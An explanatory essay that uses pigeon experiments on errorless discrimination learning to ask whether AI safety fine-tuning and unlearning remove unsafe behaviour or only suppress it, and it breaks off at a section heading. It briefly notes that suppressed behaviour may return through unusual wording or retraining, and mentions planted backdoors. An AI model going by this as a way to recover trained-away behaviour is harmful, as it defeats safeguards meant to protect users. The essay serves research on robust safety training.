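# Do Removed Behaviours Leave Traces? Errorless Learning Research and the Safety Training of AI Models

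## Errorless training, and what it would mean to remove a behaviour

Developers often find that an AI model does something unsafe, such as writing usable instructions for a weapon, and train it further until it stops. The behaviour may then be gone, or the model may still be capable of it but not show it under the conditions tested. The difference matters because a behaviour that training has only suppressed can return when a user words a request unusually, or when somebody trains the model again for another purpose.

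Older research on *errorless learning*, in which an animal or a person learns a task while making few or no mistakes, bears on this question. In the 1960s, psychologists working with pigeons compared this method with ordinary training, in which the learner makes mistakes and then stops making them. They could use the comparison to find out what lasting effects mistakes have on a learner that no longer makes them.

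### Suppression and removal in AI models

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, and it picks up much that its developers would rather it did not use. *Safety fine-tuning* is further training to make the model refuse or avoid unsafe behaviour. Developers give it dangerous requests paired with refusals, or let it answer and reward the answers that a person or another model judges to be safe. Either way, the training shifts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until the safe answer becomes the likely one. The training does not specifically target what the model learned earlier, so any internal change that produces the safe answer is enough.

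*Unlearning* is more ambitious. It is further training meant to delete particular knowledge or behaviour, such as a private address or a recipe for a toxin, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, moves them in the direction that raises it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, that gradient ascent sends the parameters along a new path rather than back along the path of the original training, and that it leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

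*Suppression* means that the behaviour no longer appears but what produced it is still present. *Removal* means that the learner is indistinguishable, on every relevant test, from a *never-trained control*, which is a learner that never acquired the behaviour but otherwise had the same training.

Shankar and colleagues use nearly the same standard. They reserve the term "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. They rank a weakening of the model's internal representations below true forgetting, and a mere change in its output below that. They reviewed the literature up to the middle of 2026, and none of the methods they covered achieved true forgetting. Retraining from scratch would achieve it by definition, but they consider this computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters. A proper control is hard to obtain for the same reason.

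A single test is enough to show that a behaviour was suppressed rather than removed, if it brings the behaviour back but does not produce it in the control. No number of failed attempts proves removal, since the next might succeed. How thoroughly to test depends on who might try to recover the behaviour. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient against a person who can only type prompts and wants to extract a copyrighted text word for word. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, because a determined attacker may have full access to the model. They also require it for backdoors, which are harmful responses that an attacker has planted in the training data and tied to a secret trigger.

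### Discrimination training, with errors and without

In a typical pigeon experiment, a hungry bird faces a small disc, or key, that can light up in different colours. The experimenter rewards pecks with grain when the key is red but never when it is green. Red is the S+, the stimulus during which a response is rewarded, and green is the S−, the stimulus during which it is not. The bird usually learns to peck red first. When green appears, the bird pecks that too, because the habit carries over from one colour to the other. Each peck at green is an *error*. The bird gets no grain for these pecks, so it gradually makes fewer of them. *Extinction* means both withholding the reward and the resulting decline in responding.

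Researchers disagreed about what happens to the tendency to peck green long before anyone trained a bird without errors. Young (1977), in *Conditioned Inhibition in an Operant Discrimination as a Function of Component Duration*, traces the disagreement to Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner. Pavlov held that an active process, inhibition, builds up and opposes the response. His evidence was that showing the unrewarded stimulus together with the rewarded one reduced the response to the rewarded one, and that a novel stimulus could increase responding to the unrewarded one again. Skinner thought extinction was just a fall in the probability of the response, with no opposing process, and he attributed the reductions Pavlov saw to an emotional disturbance. In the terms above, Pavlov saw extinction as suppression, while Skinner saw it as closer to removal.

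The learning theorists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence agreed with Pavlov about inhibition and reasoned that if it grows only when a response goes unrewarded, an animal has to make errors to learn a discrimination. In 1963 the American psychologist Herbert Terrace showed that pigeons could learn a discrimination without making errors.

Terrace varied when the green key first came on and what it looked like at that point. Krips (1971) describes the design in *"Errorless" Discrimination Learning and Transfer in the Mentally Retarded*. Every bird began by pecking the red key for grain. Some did this for weeks before the green key appeared, at full brightness and for as long as the red. For the birds in the errorless condition, Terrace introduced the green key during the first conditioning session, before pecking had become a habit. *Errorless learning in newborn chicks* (Robinson, Foster and Bridges,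 1976) reports that it was at first a dark key, presented for five seconds. A bird that has only just learned to peck a bright red key is unlikely to peck an unlit one, so the five seconds passed without a peck and the red key came back. Terrace then gradually increased the brightness and duration in three phases, until the key was fully green and stayed on for three minutes at a time.

By the end all the birds faced the same two keys, but their training histories differed. Terrace also trained birds with an S− introduced early at full strength, and with one introduced late and faded in. Early introduction worked better than late, and fading worked better than full strength, but only early introduction combined with fading succeeded in every case (twelve out of twelve).

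Over 28 sessions, the conventionally trained pigeons averaged more than 3,000 pecks at the S−, while the errorless birds averaged about 25 in total. "Errorless" is therefore a relative term. Krips writes that the twelve successes came without any errors, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 25, but he also warns that Terrace did not necessarily mean perfect responding. Robinson and colleagues count 40 or fewer responses to S− as errorless, a working rule they attribute to Terrace and others.

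Other laboratories did not always get the effect. Robinson and colleagues cite one where only 9 of 61 pigeons learned a colour discrimination errorlessly with fading. In their own experiment, all six newly hatched chicks trained with fading met the criterion, while three chicks that saw the green key at full strength from the start made over five times as many errors. Because the chicks had almost no prior experience, this result counts against the idea that fading works only because an adult bird has already learned, by trial and error elsewhere, when not to peck. In Krips's study of 29 children with intellectual disabilities, more children learned to tell two pictures apart with fading than without, but fading seemed to produce more errors.

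The errorless bird is useful for the question about AI models mainly as a comparison. A safety-trained model resembles the conventional pigeon, because it acquired a behaviour that further training then removed. The errorless bird is close to a never-trained control, because it ends up performing the same task having hardly ever pecked the green key. The control is imperfect, since the bird did learn to peck keys and made 25 errors. Still, any difference between the two birds at the end of training may be a trace of the errors.

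### The by-products on Terrace's list

Terrace believed he had found several such differences, and in 1972 he reviewed them as what he called the by-products of discrimination learning. A *by-product* is a side effect of a training procedure, distinct from the behaviour the trainer is trying to produce or stop. According to Terrace, ordinary training produces all of the following by-products and errorless training produces none of them.

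The S− becomes unpleasant to the bird. Damron (1974), in *An Experimental Study of By-products of Successive Discrimination Learning in the Pigeon*, describes how conventionally trained birds flap their wings and turn away from the key when the S− comes on. They also learn to peck a second key whose only effect is to switch the S− off for a few seconds, and Terrace found that they would keep doing so when each break required five pecks.

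Inhibition means that the S− actively suppresses responding, beyond the bird's loss of interest in it. Experimenters can measure it with a test descended from Pavlov's, in which they lay the S− over another stimulus that the bird reliably pecks and see whether the pecking drops. Young explains why this is better evidence than the older method, which showed that birds peck least at the S− and progressively more at stimuli less like it. A simple loss of responding that spreads to similar stimuli would give the same curve.

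Behavioural contrast is a rise in responding to the S+ when reward stops in the presence of the S−. The textbook case is a 1961 experiment by George Reynolds, which Staddon recounts in *Stimulus Control and Performance*. Pigeons pecked a key that alternated between red and green every minute, with grain available at the same irregular intervals under both colours. When Reynolds stopped the grain under one colour, pecking fell under that colour and rose substantially under the other, where nothing had changed.

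In peak shift, a pigeon that has learned to peck one shade (the S+) and not a neighbouring one (the S−) responds most strongly to a shade it never saw in training, on the far side of the S+ from the S−. Spence had predicted this in 1937. In his model, the tendency to peck is strongest at the S+ and falls off on either side, inhibition does the same around the S−, and the bird's behaviour follows the difference between the two. The tendency to peck changes very little near its peak, so a small step from the S+ away from the S− barely reduces it, while the same step reduces inhibition by more. The difference is therefore greatest a little beyond the S+.

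Terrace argued that all of these effects arise because pecking the S− without reward makes it aversive and inhibitory for a time, so a bird that never pecks the S− should not show them. According to Damron, he thought that contrast and peak shift disappear with extended training and that the aversion fades soon after the bird masters the discrimination. But Eliot Hearst trained birds for longer than Terrace had and, as Young notes, saw no decline in contrast. Terrace's central claim, that these effects do not occur without errors, also met resistance, above all from Mark Rilling of Michigan State University, who found them after errorless training too.

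Another effect of errors seemed to last. Terrace took birds that had learned to tell red from green and taught them to tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. He laid the vertical line over the red key and the horizontal line over the green, then removed the colours. The birds made no errors in switching to the lines if he faded the colours out, but they did make errors if he removed the colours abruptly. Krips reports that the timing of these birds' responses was permanently worse afterwards, even when they had learned the original colour problem without errors.

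### Residue and by-product

A *residue* is something left of the old behaviour itself that could help to bring it back. The effects above are not residues, because none of them is the old behaviour. A pigeon that flaps its wings at a green key is not pecking it, and the flapping does not suggest that it is about to.

If an owner scolds a dog at the front door for jumping up at visitors, the dog may stop jumping but, some months later, slink off to the kitchen whenever the bell rings. The slinking off is a by-product of the scolding, and a dog that had never jumped at anyone would do the same if its owner scolded it at the door often enough. It shows how unpleasant the training was, but not whether the dog would still jump. If the dog jumps again in a different house, or if one indulgent guest undoes a month of training in an afternoon, then something of the jumping had survived.

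A trace of a removed behaviour is easy to confuse with a side effect of the training that removed it, because both show up as a difference from an untouched learner. Giving the same corrective training to a control that never had the behaviour helps, since a side effect of the training alone should then appear in both learners. But the control never experiences the behaviour failing, so some side effects may still appear only in the learner that once had the habit. A leftover difference counts as a trace only if it makes the old behaviour easier to bring back.

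One of Terrace's findings from 1963 comes closer to a residue than anything on his list. He gave tranquillisers to pigeons that had already learned a discrimination. According to Damron, the birds that had learned with errors started to peck the S− again, and the errorless birds did not. A drug that simply made pigeons peck at anything should have affected both groups. Terrace's explanation was that the drug made the S− less aversive and so less inhibiting. If he was right, the aversion, a by-product of the training, had been suppressing the pecking and hiding a residue.

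The tranquilliser test is one example of a general way to look for a residue, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour returns, as extinguished responses in animals and people often do. Another way is to retrain the learner in the old behaviour and measure how much less practice it needs than a control that was never trained in it. Without the control, fast relearning may only mean that the task is easy. With a neural network, researchers can also record the model's internal activity and check whether the parts that used to produce the behaviour are still there and still work. These findings need to be interpreted as carefully as a pigeon's wing-flapping, because safety training can add new internal features that are not left over from the old behaviour.

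## Pigeon experiments on side effects without errors

Terrace explained the by-products by proposing that unrewarded pecking makes the S− unpleasant. If so, birds that make more errors should find it more unpleasant, and birds that make none should be indifferent to it. Mark Rilling and several colleagues tested both predictions in experiments published between 1969 and 1976. Later writers often cite Rilling's 1977 handbook chapter, which reviews experiments of this kind.

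### Escape from the S−

Rilling's group began in 1969 by giving pigeons a second key that switched the S− off, and according to Damron every bird learned to use it. But a pigeon might also peck a second key because it is frustrated and pecks at anything within reach, or because it likes a change of lighting. Terrace tested these explanations in a similar experiment in 1971 and found that the birds pecked the second key only if doing so removed the S−. Damron also checked this, and five birds whose second key only turned off its own light pecked it about twice a session, while five birds with the same training whose key removed the S− used it about 69 times.

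In 1973 Rilling, Kramer and Richards used the escape key to find out whether errors were responsible. They trained four groups of pigeons to tell two colours apart, and the groups differed only in when and how the experimenters introduced the S−. Two groups first saw it after a few sessions with the S+ alone, and two after many. Within each pair, one group saw the S− at full strength from the start and the other saw it faded in. Timing and fading strongly affect the number of errors, so the birds should have varied widely in how often they pecked the S−.

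The experimenters counted each bird's pecks at the S− and its escapes from it. The correlation between the two counts was +0.06, where +1 would mean that escapes rise in exact step with pecks and 0 would mean that there is no straight-line relation. Squaring that figure shows that differences in pecking accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in escapes. Rilling, Kramer and Richards concluded that their data did not support the view that a stimulus becomes aversive in proportion to the unrewarded responses a bird makes to it.

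Terrace also looked for a relation between errors and by-products, in work published the same year, and found none. He suggested that pigeons differ in how well they tolerate frustration. If a hundred unrewarded pecks upset one bird as much as a thousand upset another, errors could cause the aversion in both birds even if the number of errors did not correlate with its strength. This is possible, but without a separate measure of tolerance, the explanation would fit any correlation.

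Damron also does not give the number of birds, so the precision of the +0.06 correlation is unknown. With only sixteen birds, for instance, it would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.54. It is also possible that ten or twenty unrewarded pecks are enough to make the S− thoroughly unpleasant, in which case thousands more might add nothing. Even Terrace's errorless birds averaged about 25, so birds that had hardly pecked the S− at all would provide a better test.

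### Attack on a restrained pigeon

Rilling and Harry Caplan ran such a test, but measured aggression instead of escape. When food stops coming, a pigeon will often attack another pigeon nearby. The review *Avian Emotions* quotes an early description of these attacks, in which the bird pecked hard at the other's head and throat, especially around the eyes, and often pulled out feathers and bruised the skin. Pigeons in this state will also attack a projected picture of a pigeon or their own reflection in a mirror.

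Other species react to lost reward in a similar way. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of research on what happens when an expected reward doesn't arrive, mentions monkeys and chimpanzees that became aggressive when someone offered them a banana and then withdrew it or replaced it with something worse, even though the animals had made no mistake. Pigeons also attack when a supply of food ends, even if they never had to peck for it.

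In *Extinction-Induced Aggression During Errorless Discrimination Learning*, Rilling and Caplan (1973) trained pigeons to peck a green key for food and to leave the key alone when it was dark. They lengthened the dark periods gradually over the first few sessions, much as Terrace had done. A second pigeon was within reach and could not move away. They compared each bird's rate of attack during the dark periods with its baseline rate without the training.

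Most of the birds learned the discrimination without errors, yet every bird attacked more during the dark periods than at baseline. The attack rate did not fall over 45 sessions. Terrace had expected an errorless S− to be neutral and the aversion to fade soon after a bird mastered the task. The results contradicted both expectations. However, birds labelled "errorless" may still have made a few uncounted pecks, so very few errors could be enough to cause attacks.

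The next step of the experiment makes a threshold unlikely. Rilling and Caplan also stopped the food during the green periods, and attacks during the dark periods almost disappeared. If a handful of early errors had made the dark key unpleasant in its own right, the birds should have kept reacting to it, because the key had not changed and they still got no food while it was dark. The difference was that the dark key no longer interrupted a period of food. The birds had also attacked during the green periods, though less often, which is hard to explain if the S− was the only cause.

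Rilling and Caplan (1975), in *Frequency of Reinforcement as a Determinant of Extinction-Induced Aggression During Errorless Discrimination*, varied how much food the birds could lose when the key went dark. Seven pigeons learned the same discrimination without errors, this time with the other bird present only while the key was dark. On one schedule, every peck at green earned food. On the other two, food became available at unpredictable times, averaging 30 seconds apart on one and five minutes apart on the other. A bird could earn only about a tenth as much on the five-minute schedule as on the 30-second one. The birds attacked more during the dark periods under either of the two richer schedules than under the five-minute one.

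Attack was most frequent in the first 20 seconds after the green light went out. Rilling and Caplan took this to mean that the birds were reacting mainly to the end of the green period rather than to anything that happened when they pecked the dark key. This fits an earlier finding, reported in *Avian Emotions*, that pigeons attacked more intensely the more rewards they had received beforehand, and less intensely if they had free access to food.

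Escape also depends on the size of the reward, at least in conventionally trained birds. Damron trained pigeons to peck a vertical line and not a tilted one, and gave some 2.5 seconds at the food hopper for each reward and others 5 seconds. The longer time raised average escapes per session from 29 to 69 when the S− was tilted by 60 degrees, and from 48 to 86 when it was tilted by 30 degrees.

Of the seven birds in the 1975 attack experiment, only the four that attacked least showed behavioural contrast, pecking the green key faster when it alternated with the dark key than when it appeared alone. Rilling and Caplan thought that in the three that attacked most, parts of the attack response had carried over into the green periods and interfered with pecking. If so, one by-product can hide another, and a bird that lacks one of the reactions on Terrace's list may be reacting to the loss of reward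 in some other way.

### Contrast after errorless training

In 1963, Terrace saw no contrast after errorless training, but Kodera and Rilling (1976), in *Procedural Antecedents of Behavioral Contrast*, found it reliably. Their pigeons saw a green key for 60 seconds, with food available at unpredictable times averaging 30 seconds apart, and then a dark key for 60 seconds with no food.

Kodera and Rilling also varied how early and how gradually they introduced the S−, the two things Terrace had adjusted to prevent errors. Both affected the amount of contrast, regardless of how many errors a bird made.

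In Terrace's original comparison, the errorless and conventional birds made different numbers of errors because he had introduced the S− to them in different ways. Any direct effect of the introduction would therefore have looked like an effect of the errors. Kodera and Rilling found such a direct effect, so at least part of the difference Terrace saw may not have been caused by errors.

In further experiments, contrast shrank when they lengthened the green periods from one minute to three. Terrace had used three-minute periods, so contrast in his experiments may have been small and easy to miss. But contrast grew when they replaced the dark key with a red one, and Terrace's S− was also a lit key by the end of training. These two differences have opposite effects on contrast, and it is not clear how much of the disagreement they explain together.

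### Inhibition and the floor effect

Terrace's evidence that an errorless S− does not inhibit pecking came from *generalization gradients*. An experimenter might train a bird with a plain colour as the S+ and a vertical line as the S−, then count its pecks at lines of various tilts. A plain colour has no tilt, so all the test lines are equally unlike the S+. If the vertical line inhibits pecking, the bird should peck least at vertical and more as the line tilts away, which gives a U-shaped graph. Terrace's errorless birds produced a flat graph, and he concluded that the S− was neutral for them.

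Karpicke and Hearst (1975), in *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, argued that the flat line probably came from the way Terrace ran the test. He gave no food during it, and the errorless birds hardly pecked at anything. A bird cannot peck fewer than zero times, so there was no room for the S− to draw fewer pecks than the other stimuli. This is a *floor effect*, and it means that the equally low scores do not show that the stimuli had the same effect on the birds.

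Karpicke and Hearst trained pigeons with Terrace's fading procedure, using a white key as the S+ and a red or green one as the S−. They then tested the birds with a range of colours and rewarded some of the pecks, which kept them pecking. Most of the errorless birds now pecked least at the S−. A looser definition of "errorless" is unlikely to explain this result, because Terrace gave Karpicke and Hearst unpublished details of his earlier experiments, which guided both their procedure and their criteria for calling a bird errorless. He also commented on a draft of the paper.

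Rilling, Caplan and colleagues (1975), in *Inhibitory Stimulus Control Following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, compared tests with and without food after the same kind of training. They taught pigeons to tell a green key from a vertical or horizontal line, starting with autoshaping, in which a key lights up shortly before food arrives. Pigeons begin to peck such a key even though they do not have to. The green key signalled food and the line did not, so the birds came to peck green while making few errors. The experimenters then alternated the two stimuli for gradually longer periods.

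Three groups of birds went through this training, and each took a different test. One group saw lines at various tilts and could earn food by pecking any of them. Another could also earn food but saw the lines over the green key. The third saw lines over green and got no food. Both groups that could earn food pecked least at the line that had been the S− and more at other tilts. In the group without food, the curve was nearly flat. A flat curve like Terrace's can therefore result from the test, even when the S− inhibits pecking.

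Control birds, which had earned food for pecking green but had never had to tell it from a line, pecked more than the trained birds at lines of every tilt. They did so even when the lines appeared over the green key, which is close to the stricter test for inhibition derived from Pavlov's work. Distraction by something new cannot explain the difference, since it would have reduced pecking in the control birds, the only ones to which the lines were new.

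Damron cites three earlier studies, published between 1968 and 1971, that also found inhibitory gradients after errorless training. Karpicke and Hearst concluded that a stimulus becomes inhibitory because it is negatively correlated with reward, meaning that food comes when the stimulus is absent and not when it is present. A bird could learn this correlation just by watching the key.

### Evidence that errors make the side effects worse

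A University of Utah study, *Conditioned punishment by S- associated with three discrimination training procedures*, supports Terrace. It compared subjects trained with and without errors, using another measure of how unpleasant the S− had become. After discrimination training, responses to the S+ briefly produced either the S− or a neutral stimulus not associated with the absence of reward. A subject that dislikes the S− should respond less when responding makes it appear.

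Compared with the neutral stimulus, the S− reduced responding in subjects trained with errors but had no reliable effect in those trained without errors. The experimenters then tested stimuli that resembled the S− to varying degrees. All of them reduced responding more in the subjects trained with errors, and the gradients of inhibition were flatter after errorless training.

Unlike Rilling and Caplan's first attack experiment, which compared each bird with its own baseline, the Utah study gave the same test after both kinds of training, so it could show whether errors made a difference. However, one result casts doubt on the test. A third group had received an electric shock for responding to the S−. They should have disliked it most, but they responded more when responding made it appear. If the test missed aversion to a stimulus linked with shock, it could also have missed a mild aversion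 in the errorless subjects. The errorless subjects' flatter inhibition gradients might come from a floor effect, if they were responding very little by then.

Grusec's 1968 experiment, as Damron describes it, avoids this difficulty because the shocks had the expected effect. Grusec taught pigeons to tell two colours apart, some in the ordinary way and some with Terrace's fading procedure. The conventionally trained birds then showed a large peak shift, pecking most at a colour beyond the S+. The shift was negligible in the errorless birds. During further training, Grusec gave half of each group electric shocks while the S− was on, whatever the birds were doing. Among the shocked birds, the errorless ones now showed a substantial peak shift, and the conventionally trained ones showed a larger shift than before. The birds that received no shocks hardly changed.

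Grusec's results suggest that anything that makes the S− unpleasant enough can cause a peak shift, and that making errors is one thing that can do this. They also suggest that errorless training alone doesn't make the S− unpleasant enough to shift the peak, and may not make it unpleasant at all.

Terrace (1974), in *On the Nature of Non-Responding in Discrimination Learning With and Without Errors*, found a further effect of errors in human subjects. During the S−, those who had learned a discrimination with errors actively made a response that was incompatible with the rewarded one and opposite in direction, rather than simply not responding. For example, someone who had learned to push a lever for a reward might instead pull it.

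Whether errorless training weakens side effects thus depends on the side effect measured. Aversion in the Utah study and peak shift in Grusec's were clearly weaker, and either negligible or undetectable. The amount of contrast in Kodera and Rilling's pigeons depended on how the S− was introduced, not on errors. The 1973 experiment shows that attack can occur without errors, but not whether errors would have made the birds more aggressive. Errorless training is probably milder, as Terrace claimed, but he was wrong that it has no side effects.

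### Loss of reward without loss of pecking, and the reverse

When the S− is on in ordinary discrimination training, a bird gets no food and after a while stops pecking. Terrace thought the fall in pecking produced contrast and peak shift, whereas George Reynolds, who ran the textbook experiment on contrast, favoured the loss of reward. Damron reviews several attempts to separate the two.

Terrace tried to reduce pecking without reducing reward. Under one of two stimuli, a pigeon could earn food only by waiting a set number of seconds between pecks. Birds that started out pecking fast showed contrast and peak shift. Terrace maintained that they had never received less food than before. Damron doubts this, because a bird that pecks too soon has to start the wait again, which delays its food. Birds that pecked fast would probably have received less food until they learned to wait.

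In 1968 Nevin compared withholding food from pigeons with giving them food for not pecking. Pecking fell in both cases, but only the birds that lost their food showed contrast and inhibition. In 1972 Halliday and Boakes, and separately Wilkie, gave pigeons free food under one of two stimuli. The birds pecked less under that stimulus without losing any reward, and they showed no contrast.

Rilling's errorless birds showed side effects although they had little or no habit of pecking a dark key to give up. They did lose reward whenever the key went dark. The pigeons that received free food, or food for not pecking, gave up a practised habit without losing reward, and they did not show contrast. In both kinds of experiment, side effects accompanied a loss of reward, whether or not the birds had a habit to give up.

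### Why these by-products are not residues

A pigeon that has never pecked the S− has no habit of pecking it, so a remnant of that habit cannot explain why the bird attacks another as the key goes dark, or pecks faster at the green key. The experiments of Rilling and his colleagues suggest that the cause is the contrast between periods with food and periods without. Conventionally trained birds experience the same contrast. Their attacks may have the same cause, so the attacks are not evidence that the old habit of pecking the S− has survived.

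The absence of by-products also does not show that a habit has gone. The birds that Nevin rewarded for not pecking showed no contrast, but they had been pecking that key for food shortly before, and might well have started again if pecking had once more produced food. Contrast is therefore a poor sign of incomplete removal, since it appears in errorless birds, which had no habit to remove, and can be absent in birds with a recent habit. The same caution applies to side effects of safety training in an AI model, which could arise whether or not the model ever had the unsafe behaviour.

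The argument applies only to the habit that a bird acquires by pecking the S−. Pecking can also carry over from one stimulus to another. In the 1975 study of inhibition, the control birds had been trained only with green, but they pecked at lines they had never seen before. An errorless bird may therefore have some tendency to peck the S− from the start but never act on it because the S− inhibits it. If so, training suppresses a tendency in the errorless bird too, but that tendency comes from rewarded pecks at the S+ and is not a trace of past errors.

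Damron thought that the aversion comes from a conflict between this borrowed tendency and the inhibition that opposes it. Birds escaped more often and showed more contrast when the S− was tilted 30 degrees from the S+ than when it was tilted 60. This supports the idea but isn't decisive, because a more similar S− probably also attracts more errors. Damron expected fading to prevent the conflict and therefore the side effects. But Rilling and Caplan's errorless birds still attacked, even though a dark key looks very little like a green one, so conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

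Errors may still have lasting effects that these experiments did not measure. One possible effect is the stronger aversion that the Utah researchers found after training with errors, but this would tend to keep a subject from responding to the S− rather than bring the response back. It would matter for removal if it were hiding a habit that was still there. Terrace gave this explanation for why tranquillisers made his conventionally trained birds peck the S− again. Measuring attack, escape or contrast cannot show whether he was right, because none of these measures tests whether the response can come back.

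## Animal and human experiments in which a suppressed response returns

Terrace's pigeons that had learned a discrimination with errors mostly left the S− alone, but occasionally pecked it in a burst. This was one sign that the habit of pecking the S− might survive training.

### Terrace's drug experiment

In 1963, Terrace taught four pigeons to peck a horizontal white line and not a vertical one (the S−). Two learned in the ordinary way, making errors, and two learned without errors. All four had the same number of sessions, and by the end the birds trained with errors averaged less than one peck at the S− per session. Terrace then gave the birds chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, in doses from 1 to 17 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The two birds that had learned with errors pecked the S− more as the dose rose, and over 2,000 times in a session at the highest dose. The two errorless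 birds did not peck it at any dose. Imipramine, an antidepressant, likewise brought the pecking back only in birds trained with errors.

On chlorpromazine, a sedative, the pigeons pecked the S+ as often as before but were slower to start. In Ksir and Slifer's (1982) *Drug Effects on Discrimination Performance at Two Levels of Stimulus Control*, rats given the largest dose of the drug responded on fewer than half of their trials.

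Ksir and Slifer's experiment suggests another explanation for Terrace's result. Eight rats earned food by pressing the brighter of two keys. On easy trials the other key was dark, and undrugged rats almost never chose it. On hard trials it was dimly lit, and they chose correctly 95 to 98 per cent of the time. Five of the six drugs, including chlorpromazine, reduced accuracy more on the hard trials than on the easy ones. Ksir and Slifer concluded that a small but consistent difference in undrugged performance can become a very large one under a drug. The birds Terrace trained in the ordinary way still made an occasional error before they received chlorpromazine, so the drug may have worsened a slightly weaker discrimination rather than brought back an old habit. However, if the drug had made these birds confuse the two lines, they should probably have missed some pecks at the S+ too, and they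 did not.

The drug may also have acted like a change of setting. The birds had learned not to respond to the S− while undrugged, and animals often fail to apply such learning when conditions change.

With two birds in each group, the experiment shows only that pigeons which behave almost identically can differ in how easily the pecking comes back, not why they differ. The ordinary birds may have kept a habit that the errorless birds never had. Or all four may have carried over some tendency to peck from the horizontal line to the vertical one, and the errorless birds may have learned to hold it back more firmly.

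### Reversing the discrimination

Experimenters can look for a surviving habit without drugs by reversing the discrimination. They start rewarding pecks at the old S− and stop rewarding pecks at the old S+. A bird that used to peck the S− might be quick to start again.

Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, reversed the task for pigeons that had learned by Terrace's errorless procedure. These birds stopped pecking the old S+ much like control birds that had earned food for every peck in their original training. But most of them never learned the new task, because they did not peck the old S− in five days of reversal training and so could not discover that pecking it now produced food.

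One interpretation is that these birds had no habit of pecking the S− to revive, because they had hardly ever pecked it, whereas a bird trained with errors would have had one. If so, quick reversal after ordinary training would be a sign that the old habit had left a trace.

The other reading is that errorless training had thoroughly taught the birds not to peck. The 1975 study of inhibition by Rilling, Caplan and colleagues offers some support for this. Its control birds pecked at lines they had never seen, so a pigeon that knew nothing about the S− would probably have pecked at it within five days. On this reading, birds trained with errors might reverse faster simply because they had learned less restraint.

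A third group of birds could distinguish between the two interpretations. These birds would learn to peck the S+ but would not see the other colour until the reversal. If errorless birds took longer than this group to start pecking the old S−, they must have learned to hold back. If birds trained with errors started sooner than this group, their earlier pecking had probably left a trace.

Experiments also do not consistently find the slow reversal. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* compared three pigeons that first saw the S− late and at full strength with three that saw it early and faded in. All three birds in the first group and one in the second made errors while learning the original discrimination. After the reversal, five of the six began pecking the old S− at essentially the same rate. The sixth, from the second group, needed substantially more exposure. The paper's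 conclusion that an S− learned without errors delays responding more depends on that one bird.

Arantes and Machado (2011) also found no difference in *Errorless learning of a conditional temporal discrimination*. Their pigeons saw a signal lasting two or ten seconds, then chose between two keys. Pecking the red left key produced food after the short signal, and pecking the green right key produced food after the long one. One group learned by trial and error, and the other learned with significantly fewer errors. When Arantes and Machado switched the correct keys, both groups performed similarly.

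This does not contradict Marsh and Johnson, because the tasks differ in what a bird has to do. In the timing task, both keys produced food during training, so even a bird trained without errors had pecked both many times. It had a response to revive on each key and no reason to avoid either. Both readings of the slow reversal therefore predict that the two groups will perform about equally here.

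Arantes and Machado did find one lasting difference. With a delay of up to 16 seconds between the signal and the choice, the errorless birds' responses after long signals seemed less disrupted. Errors may have made the original learning less robust, but this is not evidence that the birds still tended to repeat those errors.

### Four kinds of recovery after extinction

Most of the evidence that extinction suppresses a response without removing it comes from outside errorless learning research. Researchers distinguish four ways an extinguished response can return.

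In *spontaneous recovery*, the response returns after nothing more than the passage of time. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever by the end of one session may start again at the beginning of the next. In *renewal*, the response returns when the setting changes. If a rat learns to press a lever in one box and stops pressing in a different box where no food comes, it may press again when it returns to the first. In *reinstatement*, the experimenter delivers the reward without requiring the response, and the animal begins responding again. In *rapid reacquisition*, responses earn the reward once more, and the animal gets back to its old rate much faster than it first reached it. This is a form of *savings*, the reduction in training needed to learn something a second time.

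Renewal may help explain why people who stop taking a drug in a clinic often relapse when they go home. Crossley, Maddox and Ashby (2018), in *Increased Cognitive Load Enables Unlearning in Procedural Category Learning*, suggest that treatment may teach new associations specific to the clinic while leaving the old ones intact. Returning to the old surroundings then brings the old associations back.

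*Savings in Human Force Field Learning Supported by Feedback Adaptation* gives an idea of how large savings can be. Participants learned to reach for a target while a force pushed their hand off course. The hand travelled 31.8 centimetres on average on their first attempt against the force, and 25.2 centimetres, about a fifth less, on the first attempt of a later block of training. The paper links this gain to better corrections during the movement. Such corrections might also help against other forces, so people who had practised against a different force would be a better comparison than complete beginners.

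Hélie, in *The role of posterior parietal cortex in detecting changes in feedback contingency*, summarises a 2015 review by Trask, Schepers and Bouton that used experiments on rodents to compare three theories of why extinguished responses return. One theory is that the animal stops responding before it has unlearned the response. Another is that a response with a history of frequent reward resists change, and extinction is too weak to overcome it. The third is that the animal learns to inhibit the response only in the setting where extinction took place. The review found that the third theory best explained the evidence.

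Experiments on pigeons also suggest that extinction depends on setting. *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning* (Behroozi, Sadraee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers injected drugs into specific brain areas before extinction. Blocking one visual area slowed extinction and impaired the birds' recall of what they had learned in a specific setting. Behroozi and colleagues take the general view that extinction mostly leaves the first memory in place and adds a second that competes with it.

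In one experiment, eight thirsty pigeons in a brain scanner learned to open their beaks for water when they saw one colour (the S+) but not another (the S−). The next day the water stopped. The pigeons went from responding to 77 per cent of S+ presentations to responding to 43 per cent, while their responses to the S− hardly changed.

The researchers then compared brain activity on trials when the birds kept their beaks shut. Seven clusters of brain activity distinguished the old S+ from the S− in the first half of extinction, and three did in the second half. The birds' brains therefore still responded differently to the two colours when their behaviour was the same. But this difference could reflect either the old memory or the new learning that opposes it, and the researchers did not test whether the response would return.

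Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, also confirmed that standard extinction, in which a cue appears without its usual outcome, leaves the memory intact. They report that a different learning process, involving the brain chemical dopamine, can erase it. If they are right, old learning survives because of how extinction normally works, not because of a general rule about memory.

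### An attempt to erase a learned skill

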